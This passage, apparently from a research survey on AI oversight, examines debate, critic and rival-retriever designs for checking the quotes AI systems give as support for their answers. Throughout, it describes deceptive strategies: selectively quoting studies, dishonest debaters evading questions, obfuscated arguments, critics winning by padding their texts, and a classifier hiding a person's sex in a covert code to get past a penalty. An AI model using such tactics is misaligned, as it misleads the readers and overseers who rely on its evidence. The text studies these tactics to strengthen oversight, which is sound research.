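In the previous example, when each side could quote three studies, a trusting reader's belief ended at 31% whether the record had three positive studies and seven null ones or seven positive and three null. If each side can quote five, the side with only three useful studies runs out, and the reader's belief falls to about 3.5% for the mostly null record and rises to about 76% for the mostly positive one. With seven quotes each, the belief matches the full record in both cases. Debates with an opponent therefore still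 need enough space for quotes, but a little more space helps a lot once one side has nothing left to quote.

If debaters reveal their best evidence first, the judge can also estimate what is missing, since no remaining evidence is stronger than the last item revealed. The debate can end once the losing side can no longer catch up.

Another favourable case is a question on which some facts matter much more than others. Kovařík and Carey suppose that the $i$-th feature can account for at most a $1/2^i$ share of the possible variation $L$ in the answer, and that each move reveals one binary digit of a feature. After $N$ moves by each side, the error is at most

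$$\frac{L}{2^{\lfloor\sqrt N\rfloor}}$$

so if $L=1$, sixteen moves each bring it down to 1/16. The debaters don't have to reveal everything, because what remains can't change the answer much.

All these results depend on both debaters knowing the whole world. Kovařík and Carey mention debaters with partial information as an extension but do not analyse them.

### When evidence turns into a code

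In these models the judge follows fixed rules. If the judge is instead a network that learns together with the model choosing the evidence, the two may develop a code. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with pictures of boats and islands. One program, Merlin, selects part of a picture, and another, Arthur, has to name the class from that part alone. Sea and sky appear equally often in both classes. But if Merlin shows sea whenever the picture contains a boat and sky whenever it contains an island, Arthur can learn to classify every picture correctly from evidence that is worthless to anyone who doesn't know the code.

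Wäldchen and colleagues add an adversarial selector called Morgana, who tries to make Arthur name the wrong class. Suppose Merlin and Arthur use a code in which sea means "boat" and sky means "island". Given a picture of a boat, Morgana can show Arthur the sky, and Arthur answers "island". Arthur doesn't know which selector sent the evidence, so he can avoid this mistake only by answering "don't know" to both sea and sky. Merlin can then no longer use the code and has to show the boat.

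Two error rates measure how well this has worked. The completeness error $\epsilon_c$ is the share of cases in which Merlin fails to lead Arthur to the right class, and the soundness error $\epsilon_s$ is the share in which Morgana leads him to the wrong class. Each rate is reported for the class where it is higher. An answer of "don't know" counts as an error only when Merlin sent the evidence.

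The guarantee concerns the precision of Merlin's evidence. To measure precision, take the evidence Merlin selects for one case, and draw another case at random from all those that contain it. Precision is the chance that both cases belong to the same class. For sea and sky it is 50%. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that

$$\text{precision} \ge 1-\epsilon_c-\frac{s}{1-\epsilon_c+s/B}, \qquad s=\frac{\kappa}{\alpha}\,\epsilon_s$$

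where $B$ is the ratio of the larger class to the smaller. The term $\alpha$ compares Morgana's success in finding convincing evidence with Merlin's, in cases that contain the kind of evidence Merlin uses. If $\kappa$, $\alpha$ and $B$ are all 1 and both error rates are 10%, the precision is at least 80%.

The term $\kappa$ measures how much the features spread across many examples of one class are concentrated in a few examples of the other. Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate it with 14 pictures. In one class, six pictures show a different fish each and a seventh shows six fruits. In the other class, six pictures show one of those fruits each and a seventh shows all six fish. Every fish and every fruit appears once in each class, so none of them indicates the class. Yet Merlin can use a fish to signal one class and a fruit to signal the other. This code fails only on the two pictures with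 six objects, which are also the only ones Morgana can exploit. Here $\kappa$ is 6. With that value and error rates of 10%, the bound guarantees a precision of only 50%, which is no better than chance.

Nobody has shown that $\kappa$ is small for realistic datasets. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that it can't exceed the number of different pieces of evidence in a single case, but that number is enormous for a long document. They conjecture that Merlin would struggle to find such a code even where one exists. Their tests on handwritten digits are encouraging because measured precision always exceeded the bound they calculated by assuming that $\kappa$ and $\alpha$ don't weaken it.

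The researchers also tried to make Merlin hide a person's sex from Arthur. Using census data, they trained a classifier to accept only men and penalised Merlin for showing sex. Without Morgana, Merlin conveyed it in code, showing education for men and working hours for women. With Morgana, Merlin went back to showing sex despite the penalty. When the penalty was raised further, Merlin hid sex again, but Arthur's accuracy fell to 45%, so the discrimination stopped working.

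A reader who trusts quotes also needs to know their precision. In the example of the ten studies, this is the chance that a supplement works given that at least two of its studies are positive, which is about 54%. Morgana could find two positive studies for 85% of useless supplements, so Arthur would have to learn to answer "don't know" when shown only two. If six quotes were allowed, Merlin could show six positive studies for 97% of the supplements that work, while Morgana could do so for only 5% of those that don't. Training against Morgana would thus teach Arthur the scepticism that laboratory subjects lacked, without anyone telling it how many studies exist.

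Ordinary debate does not give the same guarantee, as a counterexample from Wäldchen and colleagues shows. In a simplified version, each case is a pair of neighbouring numbers, such as 3 and 4, and its class depends on whether the smaller number is odd or even. Ignoring the ends of the range, a single number gives no information about the class, since a 4 could come from 3 and 4 or from 4 and 5. But Arthur can still classify every pair correctly if Merlin always shows the smaller number and Arthur assumes that the smallest number shown is the smaller of the pair. Morgana can only add the larger number or repeat the smaller one, and neither misleads Arthur.

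The verdict in this debate is always right, so the counterexample does not count against debate as a way of finding the truth, but it does matter for quotes. A model trained by debate may later answer without an opponent, and the user then sees only the quote that the model chose. A quote that helped win a debate may be poor evidence on its own. Merlin-Arthur training avoids this problem because Arthur has to judge each piece of evidence separately.

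### The same idea applied to retrieved documents

Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues (2025), in *Bounding Hallucinations*, adapted the method to language models that answer questions from retrieved text. Arthur is the answering model, and Merlin and Morgana each hide 60% of the text. To choose what to hide, they mask one word fragment or sentence at a time and measure how Arthur's answer probabilities change. Merlin hides the parts whose removal makes the correct answer most likely, and Morgana hides those whose removal makes a wrong answer most likely. Arthur learns to answer correctly from the full text and from Merlin's version, and to answer correctly or decline when given Morgana's.

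The team trained three small open models in this way and compared them with the same models after ordinary fine-tuning. The table shows how often each model avoided a wrong answer when it read Morgana's version of the text, counting only questions it could answer from the full text. Each cell gives the figure for ordinary fine-tuning first, then the figure for Merlin-Arthur training.

| Dataset | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
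|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD2.0 | 84%, 96% | 78%, 97% | 84%, 98% |
| HotpotQA | 26%, 90% | 28%, 92% | 24%, 92% |
| TriviaQA | 91%, 91% | 95%, 93% | 92%, 85% |

The gain on HotpotQA was very large. This dataset contains no unanswerable questions, so ordinary fine-tuning on it does not teach a model to decline, and it made all three models worse. On TriviaQA, the new training did not improve on ordinary fine-tuning and made Qwen3-4B less robust. Accuracy with the full text stayed within three points of ordinary fine-tuning throughout.

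Deiseroth and colleagues also used the masked texts as extra training examples for a search model. The correct document came first in its results 2 to 11 percentage points more often, though they had weakened the model to leave room for improvement.

The formal guarantee is less secure than these results. Deiseroth and colleagues use a bound that leaves out $\kappa$, $\alpha$ and $B$, which amounts to setting all three to 1. For Qwen3-4B on HotpotQA, this bound guarantees a precision of about 85%. If $\kappa/\alpha$ were 5 instead of 1, the guarantee would fall to about 63%.

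The setting also differs from debate before a human judge. Morgana hides text from the model that writes the answer, which trains that model not to be misled, but it never replies to the answer itself. Merlin is designed to help and has the correct answer, whereas a quoting policy is rewarded for approval of whatever it has said. Measuring either error rate also requires known correct answers. Morgana can only remove text that the system has already retrieved, so it can't bring in a larger trial that the search missed.

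### Arguments too large to check

Experiments with people revealed a larger difficulty for debate. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates that a team at OpenAI ran in late 2019 about physics puzzles, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. One debater defended the correct answer honestly and the other defended a wrong one. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

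Free-form debates didn't reliably favour honesty, even with capable judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters avoided precise answers, pretended to misunderstand questions and steered the discussion away from their weak points. The team therefore introduced rounds that each narrow the debate to one disputed claim, but dishonest debaters then exploited ambiguous wording. To prevent this, the team let a debater question a copy of its opponent from earlier in the debate, which doesn't know what has happened since. A liar then has to settle the details in advance or risk contradicting itself. In theory, this cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to a larger class, NEXP.

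One of the later fixes is relevant to selective quotation. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe dishonest arguments in which every statement is true but the whole is misleading. The rules required the honest debater to attack a single statement, and none of the statements was false. Barnes and Christiano therefore added a question to each round about whether the statements together support the answer, which the honest debater can dispute instead. A debate about verified quotes would need the same rule, since every quote is genuine by design.

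They found no fix for what they call obfuscated arguments. Their simplest example is the question of whether RSA-2048, a very large number designed to be hard to factor, has any prime factors smaller than itself. An honest debater can show with a quick test that it does. A dishonest one picks a number $X$ and argues that there is no such factor below $X$ and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these statements is false but can't say which without making progress on factoring the number. Splitting the statements further doesn't help. Almost every small statement the judge might check is true, so the dishonest debater nearly always wins. The procedure for counting articles avoided this problem only because the opponent could count each half.

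Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a debate, because a judge could learn that factoring is hard, so failing to find the flaw means little. But their debaters built similar arguments for every physics question they studied. A debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then argues that the claim implies the answer, and repeats this many times. If the answer is wrong, some of these claims will be false, but neither debater knows which. To the judge, this looks just like a long and complicated honest argument whose critic insists there must be a mistake somewhere.

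The results for PSPACE and NEXP don't rule this out, because they assume players with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano say that if the players have only as much computing power as a fast algorithm, a judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA. These are questions for which one player sends a proof and a fast judge checks it using random choices. MA is close to the row of the table in which one player supplies evidence and nobody replies. So for limited players, an opponent may add far less than the results for PSPACE and NEXP suggest.

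*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes how obfuscation arises in debate. A model may reach its answer by a short route that only another model could check, while the version a person could check is too long for the model even to write out. Debate is supposed to solve this by using the short version to find a small part of the long one. The natural way to do so is to break the question into smaller and smaller parts, which makes obfuscation possible.

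Selective quotation is often easier to deal with than obfuscation. If a model quotes one small trial, the opponent only needs to find a larger one, and the judge can read both. Obfuscation is a greater risk in a long report that draws on hundreds of sources, where the opponent may have good reason to distrust the conclusion but be unable to find the step that fails.

Prover-estimator debate, a protocol from 2025, is a partial solution because it does not require the opponent to find the flaw. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims, and its opponent, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. The prover must then choose a claim whose probability it thinks is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

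Suppose an argument holds only if all 100 of its steps are true, but one is false and neither player knows which. The estimator can give each step a probability of 99%. If the steps are treated as independent, the chance that all of them are true is only about 37%, which is too low for the judge to accept the conclusion. To win, the prover would have to point to a step for which 99% is clearly wrong, and it doesn't know of one.

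The same tactic also works against some honest arguments. If all 100 steps are true, a dishonest estimator can give each one 99%, and the prover would have to show that a step is certain rather than nearly certain. The protocol's guarantee therefore applies only to stable arguments, in which small changes to the steps' probabilities hardly affect the conclusion. An argument that needs only 60 of its 100 steps to hold would qualify. For stable arguments, an honest player can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses.

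A case based on many separate trials is probably stable, because misreading one barely changes the balance of evidence, while a long proof in which every step is essential is usually unstable. Nobody has shown how many of the questions that matter in practice have stable arguments. The theoretical guarantee also assumes that the judge is right about the smallest claims, and even if a winning honest strategy exists, training may not find it.

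## Choosing the opponent: critic, opposing debater or rival retriever

A developer adding an opponent to a quoting system has to decide what the opponent can read, whether it can search, and how it earns reward. These decisions determine which faults it can expose.

### A critic

The simplest opponent attacks an answer without offering one of its own. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one on mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where a judge model supplies the reward.) The model being trained first writes a solution. Then, under a different prompt, it reads the question and the solution, but not the hidden reasoning behind it, and writes a critique. A weaker model, acting as judge, reads the exchange and votes eight times on whether the final answer is right. If a share $r$ of the votes accept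 the answer, the solver's reward is $r$ and the critic's is $1-r$, so six accepting votes give rewards of 0.75 and 0.25. The critique comes last, except in a longer version where the solver adds a rebuttal.

In a quoting system, the critic would read the question, the answer and the quotes, which is all that GopherCite's reward model received. That is enough to challenge an inference. For example, the critic can point out that a quote about mice doesn't show that a supplement works in people.

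A mathematics problem contains everything needed to check the solution, but a question about a supplement doesn't. Suppose the policy quotes two positive studies out of ten. The critic reads the same text whether the other eight are mostly null or mostly positive, so it has no basis for changing its critique. The most useful critique it can write is a warning that the policy picked the two studies, which would lower a trusting reader's confidence in the supplement from 88% to about 54%. That helps if the supplement is useless, but does as much harm if eight of the ten studies were positive.

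A critic that also reads the pages the policy retrieved can quote contrary passages from them. For GopherCite, the critic would read up to ten pages per question and do no further searching. *MADAM-RAG*, the system in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025), instead gives each retrieved document its own agent. Each agent answers the question from its document alone, and an aggregator combines the answers and explains the result. The agents then read that explanation and may revise their answers. If all ten studies were retrieved, three agents might report a benefit and seven might report none, so the aggregator's input would show both that the studies conflict and how many are on each side. One weakness is that a press release reprinted on five websites would presumably get five agents.

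Giving a critic the retrieved pages can backfire if the policy writes its own search queries, as WebGPT did. The critic could use an inconvenient page against the policy only if the policy had opened it, so training would reward narrow searches.

### An opposing debater

An opposing debater may read the same material as a critic, but it has to defend a different answer. The judge divides its belief between the two answers, and each debater's reward is the share its answer receives. Raising doubts about the first answer therefore isn't enough if the judge finds the second even less likely.

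*Exploring Health Misinformation Detection with Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) describes a system that gives both sides something to quote. The system first prepares a set of supporting evidence and a set of refuting evidence. Two agents each open with one set, then respond to each other until the judge is ready to rule. Contrary evidence enters the debate even if a model answering alone would have ignored it. But the sets stay fixed throughout, so the agents can't quote a study that the system missed when preparing them.

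The developer must also decide which model speaks last, since a false claim in the final speech goes unanswered. Elasky and colleagues had both models speak at once in each round, so neither could read the other's current speech. This removes the advantage of the last word, but it leaves both final speeches unanswered.

When debaters take turns, a listener can learn from how one replies to the other. Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, look for the debate rules that make a listener most likely to reach the right conclusion when deciding between two informed debaters with opposite positions. In their experiments, people who heard an argument about Bangkok found a reply about Manila more persuasive than one about a more distant city. A distant counterexample suggests that the debater had no closer one. Similarly, if an answer quotes a large human trial and the opponent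 can reply only with a study in mice, a reader may reasonably infer that the opponent found no human trial with the opposite result. The reader can't draw that inference from simultaneous speeches, because the opponent must have read the first quote before choosing its own.

### A rival retriever

Only an opponent that runs its own searches can produce a study that the first search never fetched. This rival would read the question, the answer, the quotes and a log of the pages the policy opened. It would then run a fixed number of searches and return counter-quotes, briefly explaining how each one bears on the answer. Software would check the wording of the counter-quotes. The policy could search again and reply once before the judge decided. The policy and the rival could divide the reward as in the critic's game, with the rival losing some of its reward for each objection the judge rejects.

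Existing systems include parts of this design. *R-Debater* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a system that writes speeches for competitive debates, retrieves material in response to an opponent's arguments, but this material consists of similar speeches from past debates. A separate component looks for flaws in the opponent's reasoning, and its prompt forbids it to add new evidence. This makes R-Debater a critic that can draw on past debating moves, and it would be little use for finding a missing trial.

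The system in *CLAIR-Fin* (Faria, Moin and colleagues, 2026) answers questions about the annual report of Bangladesh's central bank. It splits each question into small claims and collects text, tables and charts for each one. If the evidence for a claim looks insufficient, one agent drafts a statement and another attacks it, and a serious objection leads to a new draft. Removing this debate lowered the share of exactly correct answers from 59.2% to 52.4%. A score for how well the answers follow from the evidence fell from 0.889 to 0.770, slightly below the 0.780 scored by a system that retrieves evidence once and then answers.

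Removing the debate did more harm than removing any other component the team tested. But the attacking agent doesn't search for evidence itself, and a score for how well a claim follows from the evidence can't reflect evidence that nobody collected. The system also lets claims skip the debate where selective quotation is most likely. Under its rules, a single passage of prose is just enough evidence for a claim about causes to skip the debate, so "The remedy shortens colds" could skip it with one quote from one small trial.

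The closest existing system to a rival retriever is *Tool-MAD* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which checks factual claims. One agent searches a fixed collection of Wikipedia articles and the other searches the live web. After the first round, each reads the other's answer and may rewrite its query before searching again. If the two agree and their answers are sufficiently relevant and well supported, the debate ends. Otherwise a judge decides after the last round. Jeong, Choi and colleagues also tested versions in which both agents had the same tool or neither had one. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts on 200 claims from each of four datasets.

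| Search tools | FEVER | FEVEROUS | FAVIQ | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither agent has one | 62.0 | 40.0 | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| Wikipedia collection for both | 67.5 | 60.5 | 68.5 | 56.5 |
| Web search for both | 67.0 | 60.5 | 68.5 | 55.5 |
| One tool each | 73.0 | 71.5 | 77.5 | 62.0 |

Two agents with different tools scored between 5.5 and 11 points higher than two agents with the same tool. Jeong and colleagues say this is because agents with the same tool tend to fetch the same documents.

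The other half of the idea, searching in response to what the opponent wrote, helped much less. Compared with searching for the original claim every time, it added at most 2.5 points, or five claims out of 200, and nothing on FAVIQ. This isn't strong evidence against a rival retriever, because the prompts told both agents that the goal was to reach a consensus, and neither could gain anything by finding evidence against the other. A model with a reason to disagree might write very different queries.

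### Two quotes for each side

Finding the missing studies doesn't help much if the rival has too little room to present them. Suppose a policy and its rival have both found all ten studies of a supplement. As before, a study comes out positive with probability 0.8 if the supplement works and 0.3 if it doesn't, and the reader starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that it works. Each side may show two studies, so the policy shows two positive ones and the rival two null results.

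A trusting reader multiplies the odds as usual:

$$\left(\frac{0.8}{0.3}\right)^2\left(\frac{0.2}{0.7}\right)^2 \approx 0.58$$

This gives a probability of about 37% that the supplement works. A more careful reader realises that both sides picked their studies, and concludes only that the record contains at least two of each kind. That is true of 62% of the supplements that work and 85% of those that don't, so the probability that this one works is about 42%.

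| Full record | Reader of all ten studies | Trusting reader of two quotes a side | Reader who allows for selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 positive, 7 null | 0.3% | 37% | 42% |
| 8 positive, 2 null | 99.5% | 37% | 42% |

In both cases the reader thinks the evidence is mixed, although one record is almost conclusive against the supplement and the other is almost conclusive for it. Journalists call this false balance. Here it comes entirely from the equal limit on space, since every quote is genuine and both sides know everything.

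The opponent doesn't improve the verdicts. If half of all supplements work and the reader picks the answer that looks more likely, the reader is right about 69% of the time with an opponent. A single policy that chooses its own answer and quotes two studies to a trusting reader does equally well. Both arrangements give the verdict "doesn't work" whenever there are at least two null results. With an opponent, though, the reader is 63% sure of that verdict instead of 92%, which helps when the verdict is wrong.

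*Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian* (Froeb and Kobayashi, 1996) gives a much more encouraging result for a jury that takes selected evidence at face value. In its idealised model of a lawsuit, the jury still reaches the decision that full information would justify, as long as both sides choose to produce evidence. Each side decides how much evidence to pay for, so the side with more evidence can show more of it. A limit of two quotes each prevents this.

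One remedy is to raise the limit, but the judge then has to read more. Another is to let the policy make a claim about the whole record and let the rival challenge it. For the supplement, the rules could be as follows.

1. The policy gives its answer and a list of every study that meets a fixed description, such as "randomised trials in adults". It marks each study as positive or null.
2. The rival searches and may make one challenge. It can quote a listed study to show that the mark is wrong, or quote a study that belongs on the list but isn't there.
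3. The policy may reply once, for instance by quoting a passage which shows that the missing study tested children.
4. The judge reads the disputed study and rules on that point alone.
5. If the challenge succeeds, the policy earns nothing and the rival earns 1. If the list stands, the policy earns the reader's belief in its answer, and the rival pays a fee if its challenge failed.

With eight positive studies and two null ones, the policy lists all ten, the reader becomes 99.5% confident that the supplement works, and the rival has nothing to challenge. With three positive studies and seven null ones, the policy could recommend the supplement and list only the three positives, which would make a trusting reader 95% confident. But the rival needs to find only one of the seven missing studies. Even if it has just a 30% chance of finding each one, independently of the others, it will find at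 least one 92% of the time. The policy therefore does better to say that the supplement doesn't work and list all ten studies. The judge reads at most one study, compared with four when each side shows two.

Omissions are harder to deter when the evidence is more evenly split. Six positive studies and four null ones justify a belief of 71% that the supplement works, so an honest policy gets a reward of 0.71. Leaving out one null result raises the belief to 89%, which increases the policy's expected reward if the rival's chance of finding the missing study is below about 21%. To make a reader believe the opposite answer, the policy would have to leave out several positive studies, and this increases its expected reward only if the rival's chance of finding each of them is below about 7%. A rival that is fairly poor at searching can therefore deter the policy from arguing for the wrong answer,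 but deterring exaggeration requires a better one.

Someone other than the policy should write the description of what belongs on the list. Otherwise the policy could specify "trials lasting at least eight weeks" to exclude null results from shorter trials. The calculation also assumes that the rival's chances of finding different studies are independent of one another and of what the policy found, which there is good reason to doubt.

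### Access to the same evidence

An opponent can be less useful than it seems if the policy has better access to evidence, such as more searches, a longer context or a journal subscription. The developer can prevent most of this by giving the opponent the same tools and budget. The opponent can also see any document the policy has read, because opened pages are logged.

Some evidence suggests that access to evidence matters more than skill in argument. Elasky and colleagues point out that in earlier experiments, debate helped more when the judge couldn't read the passage than when the judge could. They suggest that some of the benefit came from retrieving evidence rather than from better checking. This is encouraging for rival retrievers, since a rater of quoted answers is in the same position as a judge who hasn't read the passage.

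However, the debaters in those experiments shared a single short text. As *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* acknowledges, this is a limited kind of expertise, and the results don't show that debate extracts everything the debaters know. Searching the open web is a much larger task, and two models with the same tools may read different things.

In experiments on code and logic puzzles, Elasky and colleagues also found that critiques improved verdicts only when the critic could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could alone, and when the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two model pairings where critiques did not help, judges did much less checking of their own after seeing a critique. A counter-quote should make both conditions easier to meet, because it gives the critic information the judge doesn't have and gives the judge something specific to check.

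### Copies that make the same mistakes

Kenton and colleagues used a copy of the solver as its critic, which takes few resources and keeps the two sides equally capable. But a copy may miss the same errors as the solver. Using a different company's model may not solve the problem, because language models share many of their errors.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same developer agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy.

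The newest figures, from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), are higher. In its tests, models picked the better of two responses. The errors of GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an average correlation of 0.56, and all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. The correlation was only 0.07 when a leading model was paired with a small open model.

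To apply such numbers to a rival retriever, suppose that a policy and its rival each miss a decisive study 20% of the time. If their misses are independent, the rival also misses 20% of the studies that the policy misses. This rises to 26% with a correlation of 0.07 and to 65% with a correlation of 0.56, where the rival fails in most of the cases where it is needed. The last figure is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the correlation between models' failures to find documents. But the repeatable document choices in Xiao and colleagues' audit suggest that two copies with similar instructions would choose many of the same documents.

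Whether the overlap is harmful depends on why the study is missing. A copy of the policy may well miss a study that the policy never found, but its similar search habits make it likely to find one that the policy found and left out to make its answer more convincing. A copy is therefore more useful against deliberate omission, which the reward encourages, than against failed searches. The Tool-MAD results suggest that giving the rival a different search tool could help with failed searches. A different model might also help, though the small open models whose errors differed most from those of the leading models were also much less accurate.

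*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows why one might still prefer an argument to a vote. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, yet at least one model was right on 98.4%. A lone dissenter could win a debate by quoting the statute, even though it would always lose a vote. One shouldn't make too much of the 98.4%, though, because 15 models guessing at random among four options would include a right answer about 98.7% of the time, and a correct guess is no use in a debate unless the model can defend it.

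These studies also recorded mistakes that models made when they hadn't been asked to look for faults in a particular answer. A model that makes a mistake when answering may still notice it when rewarded for attacking the same answer. The correlations therefore show that shared errors are a serious risk for debate, but they don't show how often an opponent would miss them.

### Refutations that nobody wrote down

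A rival retriever can counter an answer with a quote only if a suitable document exists. In GopherCite's Red Bull case, even a critic without a search tool could have helped by pointing out that the quote reports an advertising slogan. That objection needs no opposing quote because the error is in the inference from the quote to the answer.

Unpublished research is a harder problem. Suppose three of the ten studies were positive and seven found nothing, but journals published only two of the seven. Even if both sides quoted everything in the corpus, a trusting reader would still end at 61% instead of 0.3%. More searching, more quotes and better incentives would not change this. Nobody could successfully challenge the list of studies either, because it would look complete.

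Sometimes another document records that the evidence is missing. A public register of clinical trials might list ten trials of the supplement when only five have published results. The rival could quote the register to show the reader that five results are missing. The reader still wouldn't know what those five trials found, but would have a good reason not to stay at 61%. Most topics have no such register.

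### Paying for objections

Kenton and colleagues gave their critic a reward of $1-r$ and tried two prompts, one telling it to confirm correct solutions and criticise only faults that mattered, and the other to make the strongest case against the solution. The reward was the same under both, so when the answer was right, the critic could do well only by misleading the judge. In early runs without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long texts. They then limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words and deducted reward for any excess. This restored the balance, but they say it also kept the critic from explaining some points clearly.

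A fee for rejected objections addresses the incentive more directly. Suppose a critic gains 1 if the judge upholds its objection and loses $f$ if not. Objecting pays only when the chance $u$ that the judge upholds the objection satisfies

$$u > \frac{f}{1+f}$$

If rejected objections carry no penalty, a critic has reason to try even hopeless ones. Suppose the judge upholds 80% of sound objections and 30% of spurious ones, and the critic gains 1 point for each objection upheld. If it loses 1 point for each one rejected, it should object only when it is at least 40% sure that it has found a real fault. If it loses 3 points, it has to be 90% sure and will leave many real faults unreported. The better the judge is at recognising spurious objections, the easier it is to set a penalty that deters them without deterring sound ones.

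Requiring evidence for each objection helps the judge with this. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) counts a critique as valid only if it comes with a "witness", such as a counterexample or a contradiction, and a verifier can check that witness within a fixed budget and upholds it. When the critique objects to an omission, the witness is a counter-quote.

Complaints that something is missing need their own rule, because it is easy to claim that a text never mentions a point. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) has such a rule for complaints that human reviewers make about scientific papers. A checking model can reject such a complaint only by quoting at least eight consecutive words from the reviewed paper, and software then verifies the quote. The model can uphold the complaint only after listing at least three terms that it searched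 for. When unsure, it must answer "unclear". A judge could use the same rule when a rival complains that an answer ignores a piece of evidence.

Neither rule prevents a critic from being selective. The peer review checker has to ignore whether a complaint is important, and a counter-quote can be accurate but misleading. If eight studies of a supplement were positive and two were null, a rival that quotes only the two null results cherry-picks just as a policy would. Every quote passes the check, and the judge has no grounds for calling the objection spurious. The policy needs a chance to reply and enough room to report the other eight studies.

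Another option is to have the models cooperate instead of compete. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models work together to find the exact point on which they disagreed and examine the evidence for each side. Non-expert judge models were then right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after a standard debate. This may well be a better way to use two models that already disagree, but it seems riskier as a basis for training. If training rewarded both models for agreeing, they could agree on the same selective case, and neither would have a reason to look for the studies it leaves out.

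## How well judges do with one adviser and with two

Adding an opponent is worthwhile only if judges reach better verdicts after hearing both sides. Early experiments on reading comprehension showed no benefit, but later ones showed one, most clearly when the judge couldn't read the source.

### Questions about a story

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to argue about science fiction stories of around 5,000 words. The questions came from a draft of QuALITY, the dataset that Wen and colleagues later used to study misleading arguments. Each question had one argument for the correct answer and one for a wrong answer, and each argument came with one to three quotes. The 194 judges, recruited online, had 90 seconds to look at the story and these materials.

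On the largest group of questions, about half of the total, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with quotes from both sides added, and 71.7% with both quotes and arguments added. The quotes helped, and the arguments added nothing. This is mildly encouraging for quote-supported answers, but these judges saw quotes for both answers, and a rater usually sees quotes for only one. Each extra quote for an answer also raised the share of judges choosing it by 2.8 points when they saw no arguments and by 4.2 points when they did. A policy could exploit this by adding quotes that don't help show which answer is right.

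The writers had no chance to answer each other, which might explain the result. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) therefore added a round of counter-arguments with their own quotes. Sixteen judges, selected for accuracy in a pilot, had up to five minutes per judgment. They were right 74.8% of the time with the story and the quotes, and 72.2% when they also read the arguments and counter-arguments, a difference that could be due to chance. When the scoring gave them little reason to abstain, the arguments made them confidently wrong more often.

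These null results are weaker evidence about the effect of an opponent than the titles suggest. Neither experiment included a condition with only one adviser, and the judges could search the story themselves, so an adviser had less to contribute.

In the next experiments, reported in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), judges read only the advisers' words, not the story itself. Quotes that really came from the story were marked. A consultant defended the wrong answer half the time. The table gives the share of correct verdicts.

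| Advisers | Judges | One consultant | Two debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, 2023 | People | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4, 2023 | People | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, 2024 | People | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, 2024 | Language models | 54% | 76% |

Most of the human advisers in 2023 came from the New York University debate team. Their judges could ask questions and decide when to stop, but dishonest consultants deceived them 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant.

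Consultants quoted more new text per round than two debaters combined (402 characters against 362), and by the end they had revealed 5.8% of the story, compared with 3.5% in debates. Judges saw more of the source with a consultant but did worse, because one person with a side to defend had picked all of it. A rater of quote-supported answers is worse off than these judges because the rater can't ask for the missing passage.

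An opponent who has read the whole story may still leave out important evidence. The honest debater did so in 46% of the debates with wrong verdicts, and in 38% the judge overlooked a clear argument the honest debater had made. In a third of the debates with wrong verdicts, the judge stopped after one round or immediately after changing sides, so nobody could answer the argument that decided the case. A fixed number of rounds would prevent some of these mistakes.

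The GPT-4 row looks good for single advisers because GPT-4 was a poor liar. Judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and only 74% when it defended the right one, presumably because its lies were easy to spot. This protection will probably weaken as models get better at arguing.

Khan and colleagues had models write up to 16 versions of an argument and used another model to pick the most persuasive. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did, because the selection helped consultants defending wrong answers more than those defending right ones. GopherCite's reranking applies similar selection pressure, although its candidates could include different answers, and the most convincing might be a true one.

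Khan and colleagues also kept the total length of each exchange equal, so debate's lead doesn't come from giving the judge more to read. Without any adviser, human judges were right 60% of the time and language models 48%, so a consultant improved the model judges' accuracy very little.

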